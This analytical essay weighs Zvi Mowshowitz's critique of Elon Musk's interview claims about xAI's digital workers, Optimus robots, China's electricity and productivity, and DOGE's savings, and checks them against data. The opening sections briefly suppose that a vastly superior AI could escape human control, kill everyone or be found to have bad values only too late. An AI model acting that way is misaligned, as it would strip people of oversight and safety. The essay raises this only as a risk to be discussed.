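Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Bensinger says that Musk may think humanity can only hope an AI will find people worth keeping, but that people can still call for an international ban. He agrees that a ban isn't the default outcome, but argues that voters can make one more likely by writing articles and calling their representatives, and that nobody has a better option.

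This answers Musk's claim that he can't stop AI, because he was talking about acting alone. If xAI closed, its rivals would carry on, but a ban would apply to all of them. At least the United States and China would have to agree to a ban and check each other's compliance, and no country had adopted one by December 2026. Bensinger doesn't estimate the odds of such an agreement. Still, Musk is better placed than almost anyone to improve them, and in March 2023, a few months before he launched xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

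He made a more modest proposal to *The Economist*. He wants the leading AI companies to meet every week or two to discuss safety, and to review each other's models before release, since rivals have the expertise and the motive to find faults. These reviews might catch a model that behaves badly in tests. But if Musk is right that nobody can control a vastly superior AI, the reviewers would have to find its bad values before it became that capable, and someone would need the power to make the company stop.

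## Whether xAI would build a digital worker by the end of 2026 and win the market

Musk expects xAI to make its money by selling digital labor. He told Patel and Collison that he would be surprised if nobody had solved "digital human emulation" by the end of 2026, meaning AI that can do anything a person can do with a computer. xAI named its project MacroHard, a joke on Microsoft's name. Musk said such an AI would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, starting with customer service. He thought xAI would eventually win the market by following the approach Tesla took to self-driving and by adding computers faster than its rivals, though he didn't promise it would be first.

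He also predicted that companies made up entirely of AI and robots would soon outperform any company with people in it. He called Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, an "infinite money glitch" because robots can build more robots.

Mowshowitz begins his reply to the forecast by repeating the word "Singularity" four times. He objects that such an AI would transform the world and probably kill everyone, making a revenue plan irrelevant, and that Musk never explains why xAI would be the company to build it. He doesn't dispute the date, although he had flatly rejected the one for orbital data centers.

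### What AI could do at a computer by December 2026

No company had an AI that met Musk's definition by early December. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

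OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports more uneven results. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. Staff probably give agents the tasks they think agents can manage, so the rate for all their work would be lower. Since Musk's claim covered anything a person can do at a computer, a 25% success rate on one ordinary kind of programming is enough to refute it.

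Musk may not be wrong by much, though. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would pass 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, in late summer 2027. If the trend holds and extends beyond software, Musk will have been a year or two early, a smaller error than is usual for him.

### What became of MacroHard

Six days after the interview came out, Musk told xAI's staff that MacroHard would be one of the company's four core areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) describes MacroHard as a software company run by digital agents. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch "Macrohard," a Playful Dig at Microsoft*, Musk wrote on X that Grok acts as a high-level "navigator", while a second AI, developed by Tesla, watches live video of a computer screen and works the keyboard and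 mouse.

In August xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released a product close to what Musk had described. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of agents that share a cloud computer, sign in to the customer's existing tools and check in only when something needs approval. The agents can use programs that have no proper interface for other software, which was Musk's main reason for thinking that a digital worker could spread quickly. But Grok Bot is still an early beta. Rakt's *Grok Bot* (2026) reports that in October Musk announced it could pass work to whichever model suits the task best, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI would have little need to send work to a rival if it had solved digital human emulation.

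At the start of December, just before the deadline, Musk publicly demonstrated the Tesla half of the design. "Groktimus", which combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology, played the video game *Diablo IV* in real time from the picture on the screen. Ham (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, notes that foreign media wanted technical verification. Even taken at face value, the demonstration shows fast reactions in one game, which is little evidence that the system could do a week of accounting.

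### Why xAI would win

Patel repeatedly asked Musk how xAI would beat rivals who were also trying new data and new algorithms. Musk joked that if those didn't work, he wasn't sure what would. His serious answer was that a digital worker is "a self-driving computer". He said a Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and puts out two kilobytes a second of driving commands. The AI has to discard all but about one part in 750,000 of that input, ignoring the leaves on a tree but noticing whether a pedestrian is looking at the car. A digital worker would do the same with a screen, putting out keystrokes and mouse movements.

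This comparison leaves out Tesla's main advantage, the driving data it collected from millions of owners. xAI has no similar group of office workers whose screens it may record. When Collison asked whether the plan was to train on vast quantities of human behavior, Musk said he would need at least three more Guinnesses before giving away his most sensitive secrets.

Mowshowitz also calls Tesla's self-driving decent but not solved. That was fair in February 2026. The version Tesla sold to car owners had "Supervised" in its name and required a driver ready to take over, and the company had only just begun to carry some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car. Musk was therefore using a project that was unfinished and years behind his own schedule as the model for a digital worker he expected within eleven months.

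By August Musk was describing xAI's position much as Mowshowitz had. SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites five anonymous insiders, quoted by The Information, who said Musk told Cursor's staff at his first meeting with them that xAI had "fallen behind". Buying a company to catch up is a reasonable strategy, but it differs from the Tesla route.

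### "A technological failure"

In his postscript, Mowshowitz calls xAI "a technological failure" but a commercial success, because the market funded it and Musk sold it to SpaceX. He argues that xAI imitated its rivals by chasing measurable scores, and hoped to pull ahead with more computing power, an edgier chatbot and Musk's genius. His evidence is mostly press reports, including one that cites an anonymous former employee who thought the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase".

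The rankings support Mowshowitz's view of who leads. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index and an OpenAI model second. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, the model led on three of the ten rows in the published benchmarks, according to Hamamoto (2026). That is a poor result for a company that meant to win, but it would be odd to call it a failure, since very few companies can train a model that leads on any benchmark.

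His evidence of commercial success was weak. Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI, so the sale showed little about what an independent buyer would have paid, and xAI was losing a lot of money. The table gives results for SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes the social network X. The figures up to March 2026 come from Tunguz, a venture capitalist, and jmaietta, who tabulated the share-sale filing. Later figures come from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

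| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $0.8 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $2.6 billion | Loss of $1.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.6 billion | Probably a profit |

The last entry is an inference. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, of which $2.37 billion came from Starlink and related services. That leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together, and the rocket business usually loses money.

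Most of this growth didn't come from Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use xAI's Colossus data centers, according to the filing as quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Google also rents computers from xAI, and the segment's revenue includes Cursor's sales from the middle of August.

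xAI is now supplying computing capacity to Anthropic, one of the companies it most needs to overtake. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reasonably concludes that if Grok were the company's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last customer allowed to rent the servers that train it. The article also describes the rented capacity as dormant. This counts against Musk's belief that xAI could win by adding hardware fastest, because xAI seems to have had more computers than it had good uses for and still fell behind.

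The rental business has its own risks. Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, and the AI segment spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Boucher's *SpaceX Q3 2026* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to roughly double its total capital spending in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. Still, building data centers this large and this quickly is a technological achievement, and competitors pay heavily to use them. Mowshowitz's verdict fits Grok's attempt to take the lead much better than the company as a whole.

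### Trillions of dollars, and then what?

Musk put customer service at about 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars a year. He said there would be "no barriers to entry" because AI could use the same apps as outsourced workers. He also said the most valuable companies already produce only digital files, since Nvidia sends chip designs to Taiwan and Apple sends phone designs to China, and that an AI able to produce such files could create a company of that size overnight.

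The lack of barriers is a problem for Musk's revenue forecast. He told Patel that every AI company would build a digital worker. If several of them offered customer service at a tenth of the present price, the trillion-dollar market would shrink to about $100 billion, which they would have to share. The savings would go mostly to the businesses that buy the service and to their customers. Nvidia's files, by contrast, are worth so much because, as Musk said, nobody else can make files that good. Mowshowitz doesn't raise this objection, but it hurts Musk's plan even without a singularity.

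Mowshowitz's own objection is right about a digital worker that can do everything people do at computers. That work includes AI research, so such an AI could also design better AI, and after that no one should expect an ordinary market for customer service. Mowshowitz asks what use SpaceX stock would be to people who are dead or no longer in charge. Musk needed to answer that question because he had already predicted that humans would lose control, but he didn't.

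The objection is weaker against the incomplete digital workers that companies sell now, which bring in billions of dollars without having transformed everything. A company that can't pay for its computers will also have no say in what happens later. Mowshowitz adds that he wouldn't much care about the business plan even if he were confident that everyone would live and humans would stay in charge. But if property rights survived in that case, whoever owned the most capable AI might own a large part of the economy, and the shares would matter more than ever.

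Musk did look beyond the revenue at one point. He said that making human companies more productive was "simply a short-term thing", because companies made up only of AI and robots would beat them. He argued that a laptop with a spreadsheet now does far more calculation than whole buildings of people used to do by hand, and that the spreadsheet would be worse if people still calculated some of the cells.

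The analogy works once AI is better than people at every step, because then a person only slows the work down. While AI is unreliable, a person who catches mistakes along the way is worth having. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time. In September xAI announced a livestream in which Grok Bot would build a company from scratch. BASENOR's *SpaceXAI to Livestream Building a Company From Scratch With Grok Bot* (2026) sensibly proposed testing whether outside customers could use what Grok Bot made.

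Musk also contradicted himself. He said that all-AI companies would win "very quickly", but a few minutes later he told Patel that Tesla would keep adding human employees as its robots took over some of the work. If he is right about all-AI companies, Tesla would lose to them by following that plan.

### Steering a robot like a video game

Musk said that a digital worker is the most AI can be until there are physical robots. Mowshowitz replies that the robots already exist and the missing part is the ability to control them. He writes that an AI that could do anything a person can do with a computer would solve this, because it could steer a robot remotely "like it was a video game".

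This argument is logically sound. People already control robots remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, for example, human operators helped Optimus robots serve drinks and chat with guests. A full emulation of a person at a computer should be able to do the operator's job.

But the AI could operate a robot's hands only as well as a person does, and people are slow and clumsy at it. For delicate work, operators usually wear a headset and gloves that track their fingers, because a hand can move in more than twenty ways and a mouse tracks only two. They rely on a lifetime of using their own hands, which an AI trained on screens and keystrokes wouldn't have. They also can't feel much of what the robot touches, and people with numb fingertips struggle to strike a match even when they can see what they are doing.

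Speed is another difficulty. When a glass starts to slip, the hand has to tighten within a fraction of a second, and a large model that reasons for several seconds before each action will drop it. Engineers deal with this by giving the robot a small, fast program for movement and leaving the planning to a larger model. Patel suggested that arrangement for Optimus, and Musk agreed that Grok would "orchestrate" the robots. Groktimus handles a fast game by watching the screen, which makes Mowshowitz's idea look more plausible than it did in February. But a game has a limited set of controls and doesn't involve gripping physical objects.

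Even perfect control would solve only one of Musk's three hard problems in robotics, which are real-world intelligence, the hand and manufacturing at scale. He said the hand is harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined. No one sells suitable parts, so Tesla had to design its own motors, gears and sensors. Musk said of a hand with all the movement of a human one, "Optimus will have that. Optimus does have that," so it is unclear whether the robot already has one.

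### Learning by practice

Patel pointed out that Tesla can't collect data for Optimus as it did for its cars, because people will drive a car that can't drive itself, but nobody wants a robot that doesn't work. Musk called this "an important limitation". His solution is an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 30,000 robots would practice tasks while millions of simulated robots do the same. Simulations never match reality exactly, so a movement that works in simulation may fail in reality. Tesla would use the physical robots to find and correct for these differences.

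Mowshowitz writes that he basically buys this, and it is the part of the robot plan with the best precedent. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers varied the friction, weights and sizes in the simulation so widely that the real world became one more variation. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% on the hardest. The method can work, but the result can be unreliable even with one object that never changes shape, and laundry and wiring are harder to simulate.

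Mowshowitz doesn't see why Musk has the edge. If digital workers are everywhere and robots can learn from simulation, any company with good AI could train the robots. Tesla would still have its factories and custom hand, which Mowshowitz doesn't weigh, but Chinese manufacturers have factories too. Musk may hope to gain an edge by combining his companies. He dodged Collison's question about merging xAI with Tesla, but SpaceX's third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) refers to "the evaluation of a potential combination with Tesla".

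### Robots building robots

Musk told Patel and Collison that the third version of Optimus was the right one for making about a million robots a year, and that Tesla would want a fourth before trying for ten million. He didn't say when Tesla would reach a million. He warned that production would start "agonizingly slow" because so many of the parts are new. A week before the interview came out, Tesla had said it would stop making two of its older car models and use the space in its Fremont, California, factory for a line that could make a million Optimus robots a year.

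A million robots a year means finishing one every 32 seconds, day and night, and Tesla has shown no sign of output on that scale. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tours Optimus Production Line in Fremont* (2026) reports that Musk toured the line around the beginning of July. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that by October Tesla had reduced the memory in its next two AI chips so that it could build more robots. Musk said the effect on performance would be negligible. He had hoped to build about 5,000 robots in 2025, and Tesla fell well short. But he was more careful than usual in the interview and told Patel to expect a slow 2026.

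Musk's larger claim is the "infinite money glitch." He said that a robot's usefulness is roughly its intelligence multiplied by the power of its chips and the dexterity of its body, and that all three are growing exponentially. If each doubled every year, usefulness would grow eightfold each year. But because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them keeps usefulness low, so a brilliant robot with a bad hand still can't do much in a factory.

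The glitch also depends on robots doing nearly all the work of making robots. When Patel asked how much of the human work in a Tesla factory the third version could do, Musk guessed 10–20%, maybe more. If robots did a fifth of the work, the same number of people could make at most 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That would be worth a lot to Tesla, but it would be a one-time gain. The loop starts only when people's share of the work gets close to zero. A thousand robots, each building one more a year without help, would become about a million in ten years.

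Collison asked whether land or copper would run short first. Musk conceded that the money wouldn't be infinite but thought the economy could grow a millionfold. Tesla has already run into a limit on memory. In October Musk said that humanoid robots' demand for it "will exceed everything else on Earth", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* (2026). Until robots can also build and run memory factories, their numbers can grow only as fast as chipmakers supply the memory.

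## Whether China wins unless robots intervene

Musk also wants robots because he thinks the United States can't keep up with China without them. He told Patel and Collison that China has four times as many people and that they work harder on average, while Americans have grown complacent, like a sports team that has won for too long. He thought China might also produce more per person. Americans who work in one industry can't work in another at the same time, he said, so the country will "run out of humans". He predicted that China's electricity output would pass three times America's in 2026, and called electricity a reasonable proxy for the economy. He expects China to "utterly dominate" unless there are breakthroughs, mainly in robotics.

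Mowshowitz tells Musk to consult an economist but doesn't say what the economist would tell him. He points out that China has very low fertility and high youth unemployment, and that many people would love to come to America and take the jobs. He calls the problem "terminal hardware manufacturing brain", by which he seems to mean judging a country only by the physical goods it makes.

Musk and Mowshowitz agree that the United States should build more power plants and remove most of the obstacles to building them. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Musk then doubted the government could do much. It is odd, because Musk had just criticized the solar tariffs and soon agreed that ore refining deserved government help. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Even with such help,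 new refineries will take years to build, but the country can build them without waiting for robots.

### The electricity forecast

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), published less than three weeks before the interview. Use grew by 3.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), from 国家能源局, China's National Energy Administration. At that pace, the total for the year will be about 10,750 terawatt-hours. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the US government's energy forecast, projects American output of 4,539 terawatt-hours.

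The ratio is therefore about 2.4, hardly higher than in 2025. For Musk to be right, China would have had to increase its output by 31% in a year.

He may have been thinking of capacity, the amount power plants could produce if they all ran at full power. China had 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is roughly three times the American total, but nearly half of it is solar and wind, and the average Chinese plant produced only about a third of what it could have running nonstop at full power.

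Musk is right about the direction. The energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* reports that China installed 378 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, more than the 274 gigawatts the United States had in total. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency expects electricity demand to grow by 4.9% a year in China and close to 2% in the United States until 2030. If both countries continued at those rates, Chinese demand would reach three times American demand in about 2035.

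### When electricity tracks output

Electricity use has a respectable history as a proxy for economic output. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran the industrial province of Liaoning and later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he didn't trust the province's GDP figures and watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. This makes sense for one place over a short period. If factories keep making the same things in the same way, 10% more goods will take roughly 10% more power.

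It works much less well between countries that do different kinds of work. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours to make a ton of metal worth around $3,000. The same electricity would power the offices of a few lawyers for a year, and they would bill far more than $3,000 in that time.

Industry and construction used 64% of China's electricity in the first ten months of 2026 and produce about 36% of its GDP. Services used 20% and produce about 58%, so a yuan of industrial output takes about five times as much electricity as a yuan of services. In the United States, industry and construction produce about 18% of GDP, and services produce most of the rest. If both countries used electricity at China's rates in each sector, China would need about 40% more than the United States to produce the same GDP.

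China also uses electricity for jobs that Americans do with natural gas and gasoline. Electricity supplies more than 27% of the energy that Chinese consumers and businesses use, compared with just over 20% in the United States, according to the IEA. Musk's proxy therefore includes the energy used by an electric car in Shanghai but not by a gasoline car in Houston.

Even within one country, electricity output doesn't always track economic growth. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) notes that American output was roughly flat from 2010 to 2020, but the economy grew by about a fifth. Weather also affects electricity use. Chinese households used 6.4% less power in October 2026 than a year earlier, which Yicai Global's *China's Household Electricity Use Falls 6.4% in October* (2026) attributes mainly to milder weather and an unusually high figure the year before. Electricity use can also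 make an improving economy look weak. 王 (2026), in *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%*, quotes an industry official who said that power use in energy-hungry manufacturing had fallen for three months in a row, while high-tech and equipment makers led the growth.

### Industrial capacity and the whole economy

Whether Mowshowitz's objection holds depends on whether Musk was talking about the whole economy or only about industrial capacity. In Patel's transcript, Musk calls electricity a proxy for "the economy" and then for "the real economy", but he draws the narrower conclusion that if China makes three times as much electricity, its industrial capacity will be roughly three times as large. He predicted Chinese domination in answer to a question from Patel about manufacturing, energy and raw materials. Mowshowitz quotes that prediction and the sentence calling electricity a proxy for "the economy", but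 leaves out Patel's question and the sentence about industrial capacity, so Musk seems to be talking about the economy as a whole.

The GDP figures in the table come from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, and DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*, which uses World Bank data. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity applies the same prices to goods and services in China and the United States, so it is the better guide to how much each produces.

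| Measure | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.40 billion | 342 million | 4.1 |
| Electricity, 2026 | 10,750 TWh | 4,539 TWh | 2.4 |
| Value added by manufacturing, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | $41.2 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 1.3 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | $21.6 trillion | $32.6 trillion | 0.7 |

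If Musk's "three times" refers to the whole economy, it is badly wrong and Mowshowitz's complaint is fair, but it is a reasonable guess for industry. China makes about twelve times as much steel as the United States and more than three times as many motor vehicles, but the total value of its factory output is less than three times that of the United States.

Musk was also close on raw materials. He said China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, a share of 67%. In 2025 the IEA studied 20 strategic minerals and found that China was the largest refiner of 19, with an average share of about 70%. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, as Musk said. Its share is smaller for some metals that industry uses in bulk, including copper, of which it refines less than half.

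The best reply to Mowshowitz's joke is that GDP understates the importance of these materials. Rare-earth magnets are a tiny market, but Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because Chinese export controls had left it short of magnets. Musk's own plans have a similar weakness. He wants to make solar cells in the United States, but Fortune cites reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment from Chinese suppliers.

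Patel also mentioned AI in his question, where electricity is a poor guide to who will win. China has plenty of power but can't make the best chips because, as Musk said elsewhere in the interview, it can't buy the machines needed to make them.

### People and what they produce

Musk recognizes that a country's output depends on how much each worker produces as well as on how many workers there are. He said America would do a quarter of what China does if productivity were the same, and then suggested that China might be ahead on productivity. Mowshowitz states this more strongly in his takeaways, where he writes that Musk thinks the Chinese are "already more productive".

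Average productivity is far from equal in the two countries. China has roughly 730 million workers and the United States 163 million, but an American worker produces a little over three times as much as a Chinese one at purchasing power parity, and more than six times as much at market exchange rates. Musk has a better case on effort. Employees of Chinese firms work about 49 hours a week, according to official figures, and American private-sector employees about 34, though the American average includes many part-timers. But because Chinese employees work longer hours, the productivity gap is even wider per hour than per worker.

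Musk may be generalizing from Tesla, whose Shanghai factory makes more cars than its California one. The best Chinese factories are probably as productive as any in the world, but average productivity nationwide also includes the roughly one-fifth of Chinese workers who farm, often on tiny plots.

Musk was roughly right about American births but did not mention China's. American fertility fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in 1972 and is now about 1.6, while China's is about 1.0. Musk said deaths were about to outnumber births in the United States, but they have done so in China since 2022. China had about 7.9 million births in 2025 and the United States about 3.6 million, so China's four-to-one lead in population shrinks to about two to one among newborns. China's low birth rate strongly supports Mowshowitz's case over several decades, but it does little to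 answer a forecast about the next few years, because children born in 2025 won't start work until the 2040s.

Mowshowitz is right about youth unemployment too. Among Chinese people aged 16 to 24 who weren't students, it reached 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.5% in December. This shows China can't find work for everyone, so having four times as many people as America doesn't automatically mean producing four times as much. But it also means China has workers in reserve, which doesn't help his case that America has enough workers.

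### Where immigration helps

A labor shortage seems unlikely to be what limits ore refining, Musk's main example, because a refinery is mostly equipment and a large one may need only a few hundred workers. American companies have built few refineries because Chinese refiners charge such low prices and permits take a long time. Robots might lower the cost of building a refinery, but they wouldn't speed up permitting.

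Factories in general need many more people. To match the value of China's factory output at today's American productivity, the United States would need to add roughly 8 million manufacturing workers to its current 13 million or so, an increase of about 60%. It would not need to match China's manufacturing workforce of more than 100 million, which no plausible amount of immigration could do. Gallup's surveys have found well over 100 million adults worldwide who say they would like to move to the United States. Mowshowitz's answer therefore works in principle, although many of the immigrants would need training, and someone would have to build the factories.

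The difficulty is political, and Mowshowitz doesn't mention it. The Census Bureau estimates that net immigration fell from 2.7 million to 1.3 million in the year to mid-2025. At that rate, reaching 8 million would take six years even if every immigrant, children included, took a factory job. In September 2025 the administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The same month, immigration agents detained 475 people at a battery plant under construction in Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of them there to install equipment for the sort of factory the government wants. America's shortage of workers is therefore partly a choice, as Mowshowitz says of its electricity shortage, but voters may not choose differently soon.

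### Whether robots would favor America

Musk's alternative looks more feasible by the same arithmetic. If one robot working around the clock could replace three people, fewer than 3 million robots would do the work of 8 million people. Musk plans to make a million of the current version of Optimus a year, so they would take about three years to build, though no robot can yet do most factory jobs.

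Patel objected that China has more skilled factory workers, so it can build more robots, which can then build still more, and it "gets the Optimi future first". Musk answered, "Well, we'll see. Maybe." Patel added that Tesla needs a lot of manufacturing to make the first million robots, but the robots are supposed to provide that manufacturing. Musk said Tesla could close that loop "pretty quickly" with a small number of robots, but didn't explain why a Chinese company couldn't do the same.

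China is starting ahead in robotics. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Chinese companies also shipped most of the roughly 13,000 humanoid robots that the research firm Omdia counted in 2025. Musk says Optimus will be smarter and have better hands than cheap Chinese models, and if he is right, America could lead for a time. But robots would make up for America's smaller population only if China couldn't soon build equally good ones in larger numbers, and Musk gave no reason to think it couldn't.

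## Whether DOGE, the debt and fear of government fit Musk's view of AI

Musk told Patel and Collison that AI and robots would bring double-digit economic growth within years. Patel asked why, in that case, he had bothered with the DOGE cuts. Musk answered that waste and fraud are bad in themselves and that the national debt had worried him. Without AI and robots, he said, the country is "1000% going to go bankrupt". He hoped DOGE could delay bankruptcy until the robots arrived.

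Mowshowitz writes that Patel's question "goes unanswered", apart from Musk's remark that the country would be in trouble without AI. That is unfair, because Musk also answered that he was buying time, which Mowshowitz's summary leaves out. Mowshowitz's main objection still applies to that answer. He argues that the cuts were never likely to change much even without AI, so Musk should not have spent his political influence on them. He also complains that Musk said nothing about the damage, above all to PEPFAR, the US program against HIV abroad. He calls Musk's figures "disingenuous talking points" and declines to go through them. Some are badly misleading, though others are sound.

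### Musk's figures

Musk was right that interest on the debt costs more than the military. In the 2025 fiscal year the government paid about $970 billion in net interest and spent about $917 billion on defense. Defense may soon cost more than interest, since President Trump has promised to raise defense spending to $1.5 trillion a year (Fortune, 2026). Literal bankruptcy is unlikely, because the United States borrows in its own currency and the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, thinks some form of crisis is "almost inevitable" unless policy changes (Fortune, 2026).

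Musk said the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had put fraud during the Biden administration at roughly half a trillion dollars. GAO's estimate, published in April 2024, was $233 billion to $521 billion a year, so Musk's figure was near the top of the range. The data came from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, about two-thirds of which fell in Trump's first term. Those years also included the pandemic, when emergency programs paid out huge sums with few checks.

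Patel countered with a 2024 inspector general's report. He remembered it as finding $70 billion of Social Security fraud over seven years, or $10 billion a year, and wondered where the other $490 billion was. The inspector general's figure was $71.8 billion over eight fiscal years, and it measured improper payments, meaning payments of the wrong amount or to the wrong person. Many are honest mistakes, such as when someone on disability benefits goes back to work and the agency is slow to reduce the check. The figure also covers a single agency, while GAO tried to estimate fraud across the whole government, including undetected fraud, so the two numbers could both be right.

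Musk's best-known example was that Social Security listed 20 million people as alive who were over 115 and "definitely dead". In 2023 the agency's inspector general found 18.9 million people aged 100 or older with no date of death on file, so Musk's number is roughly right for centenarians but too high for people over 115. Only about 44,000 of them were receiving Social Security payments, which is fewer than the number of living centenarians in the country. Musk said some of the people he was describing were getting payments, but since 2015 the agency has automatically stopped paying anyone who reaches 115.

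Musk thought most of the fraud was a "bank shot", in which a thief uses a dead person's identity to claim money from another agency that only checks whether Social Security lists the person as alive. This does happen. DOGE reported $333 million in small-business loans and $59 million in unemployment benefits to people supposedly over 115. Even if all $392 million was fraud, that is less than 0.1% of half a trillion dollars.

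Musk also said that one simple reform would probably save $100–200 billion a year. DOGE had required every Treasury payment to carry a code linking it to money Congress had approved. This is a sensible rule, because agencies had often left the field blank. But the code makes payments easier to trace, and blocks a payment only when the agency has no valid code to enter. Musk told Patel that most fraud is in programs such as Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security, and the payment for a doctor's false Medicare bill would still carry a valid code. Musk didn't explain how he calculated the saving, and it is hard to see how a calculation would reach even $100 billion.

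When Patel pressed him, Musk tried to estimate total waste and fraud from first principles. He said that calling the government 90% efficient would be generous, so the total must be at least $750 billion a year. Patel called this a strange method. The 90% is only a guess, and the total mixes waste with fraud. Musk's comparison with PayPal was better. He said the company had struggled to hold fraud to about 1% of payments, so a less careful government probably loses more. GAO's range supports him because it equals 3–7% of federal spending commitments.

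### What DOGE saved

Musk says most of the fraud is in benefit programs, but DOGE mainly cut contracts, grants, leases and staff. On a web page called the Wall of Receipts, it claimed $215 billion in total savings, including $110 billion from individually listed contracts, grants and leases. GAO audited that list in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) and found that agencies had never terminated almost 2,000 of the roughly 13,500 contracts listed as terminated. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from one health contract that the Defense Department had not changed. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the grant savings.

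GAO examined 21 contracts for which DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings. Agencies had taken back $77.8 million already committed to those contracts, about 1% of the claim. That understates the possible benefit, because agencies also reduced the maximum they might spend on some contracts in future. The Air Force, for example, cut the value of one by $3.75 billion. But Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026) reports that an Air Force official told GAO the service might end up spending more, because it has to award new contracts for the missing work. The 21 contracts are too few to represent the rest, but in a separate review GAO found a similar pattern at the Department of Homeland Security, which ended 438 contracts wholly or partly and recovered a net $92 million.

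### How much time the cuts could buy

Economists usually judge a country's debt against its yearly output. The ratio changes each year by a simple rule:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

The US government's debt to outside lenders is now about equal to a year's output, so the ratio of debt to output starts at 100%. If the government pays 3.4% interest on average, output grows by 4% a year in dollars (half of it inflation), and the deficit before interest is 2.6% of output, then the ratio after one year is 100 × 1.034 ÷ 1.04 + 2.6, or about 102%.

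Nobody knows how much DOGE saves each year. A generous guess is $65 billion, or 0.2% of US economic output. That includes roughly $35 billion in pay and benefits from employing about 250,000 fewer federal workers, and $30 billion from cuts to contracts and grants.

| Scenario | Debt as a share of output after ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 120% |
| DOGE saves $65 billion a year (0.2% of output) | 118% |
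| DOGE saves its whole claimed $215 billion every year | 113% |
| Government ends $521 billion a year of fraud, the top of GAO's range | 104% |
| Output grows one percentage point faster | 110% |
| Output grows by 12% a year (10% plus inflation) | 64% |

One extra percentage point of growth would reduce debt relative to output about five times as much as the generous estimate of DOGE's savings, and the growth Musk expects would reduce it far more. With those savings, debt after ten years would be at the level it would otherwise have reached after nine, a delay of one year. If the robots arrive in three years, the delay by then would be less than four months. That would matter only if the country were so close to a crisis that debt of 105% of output was safe and 106% was not.

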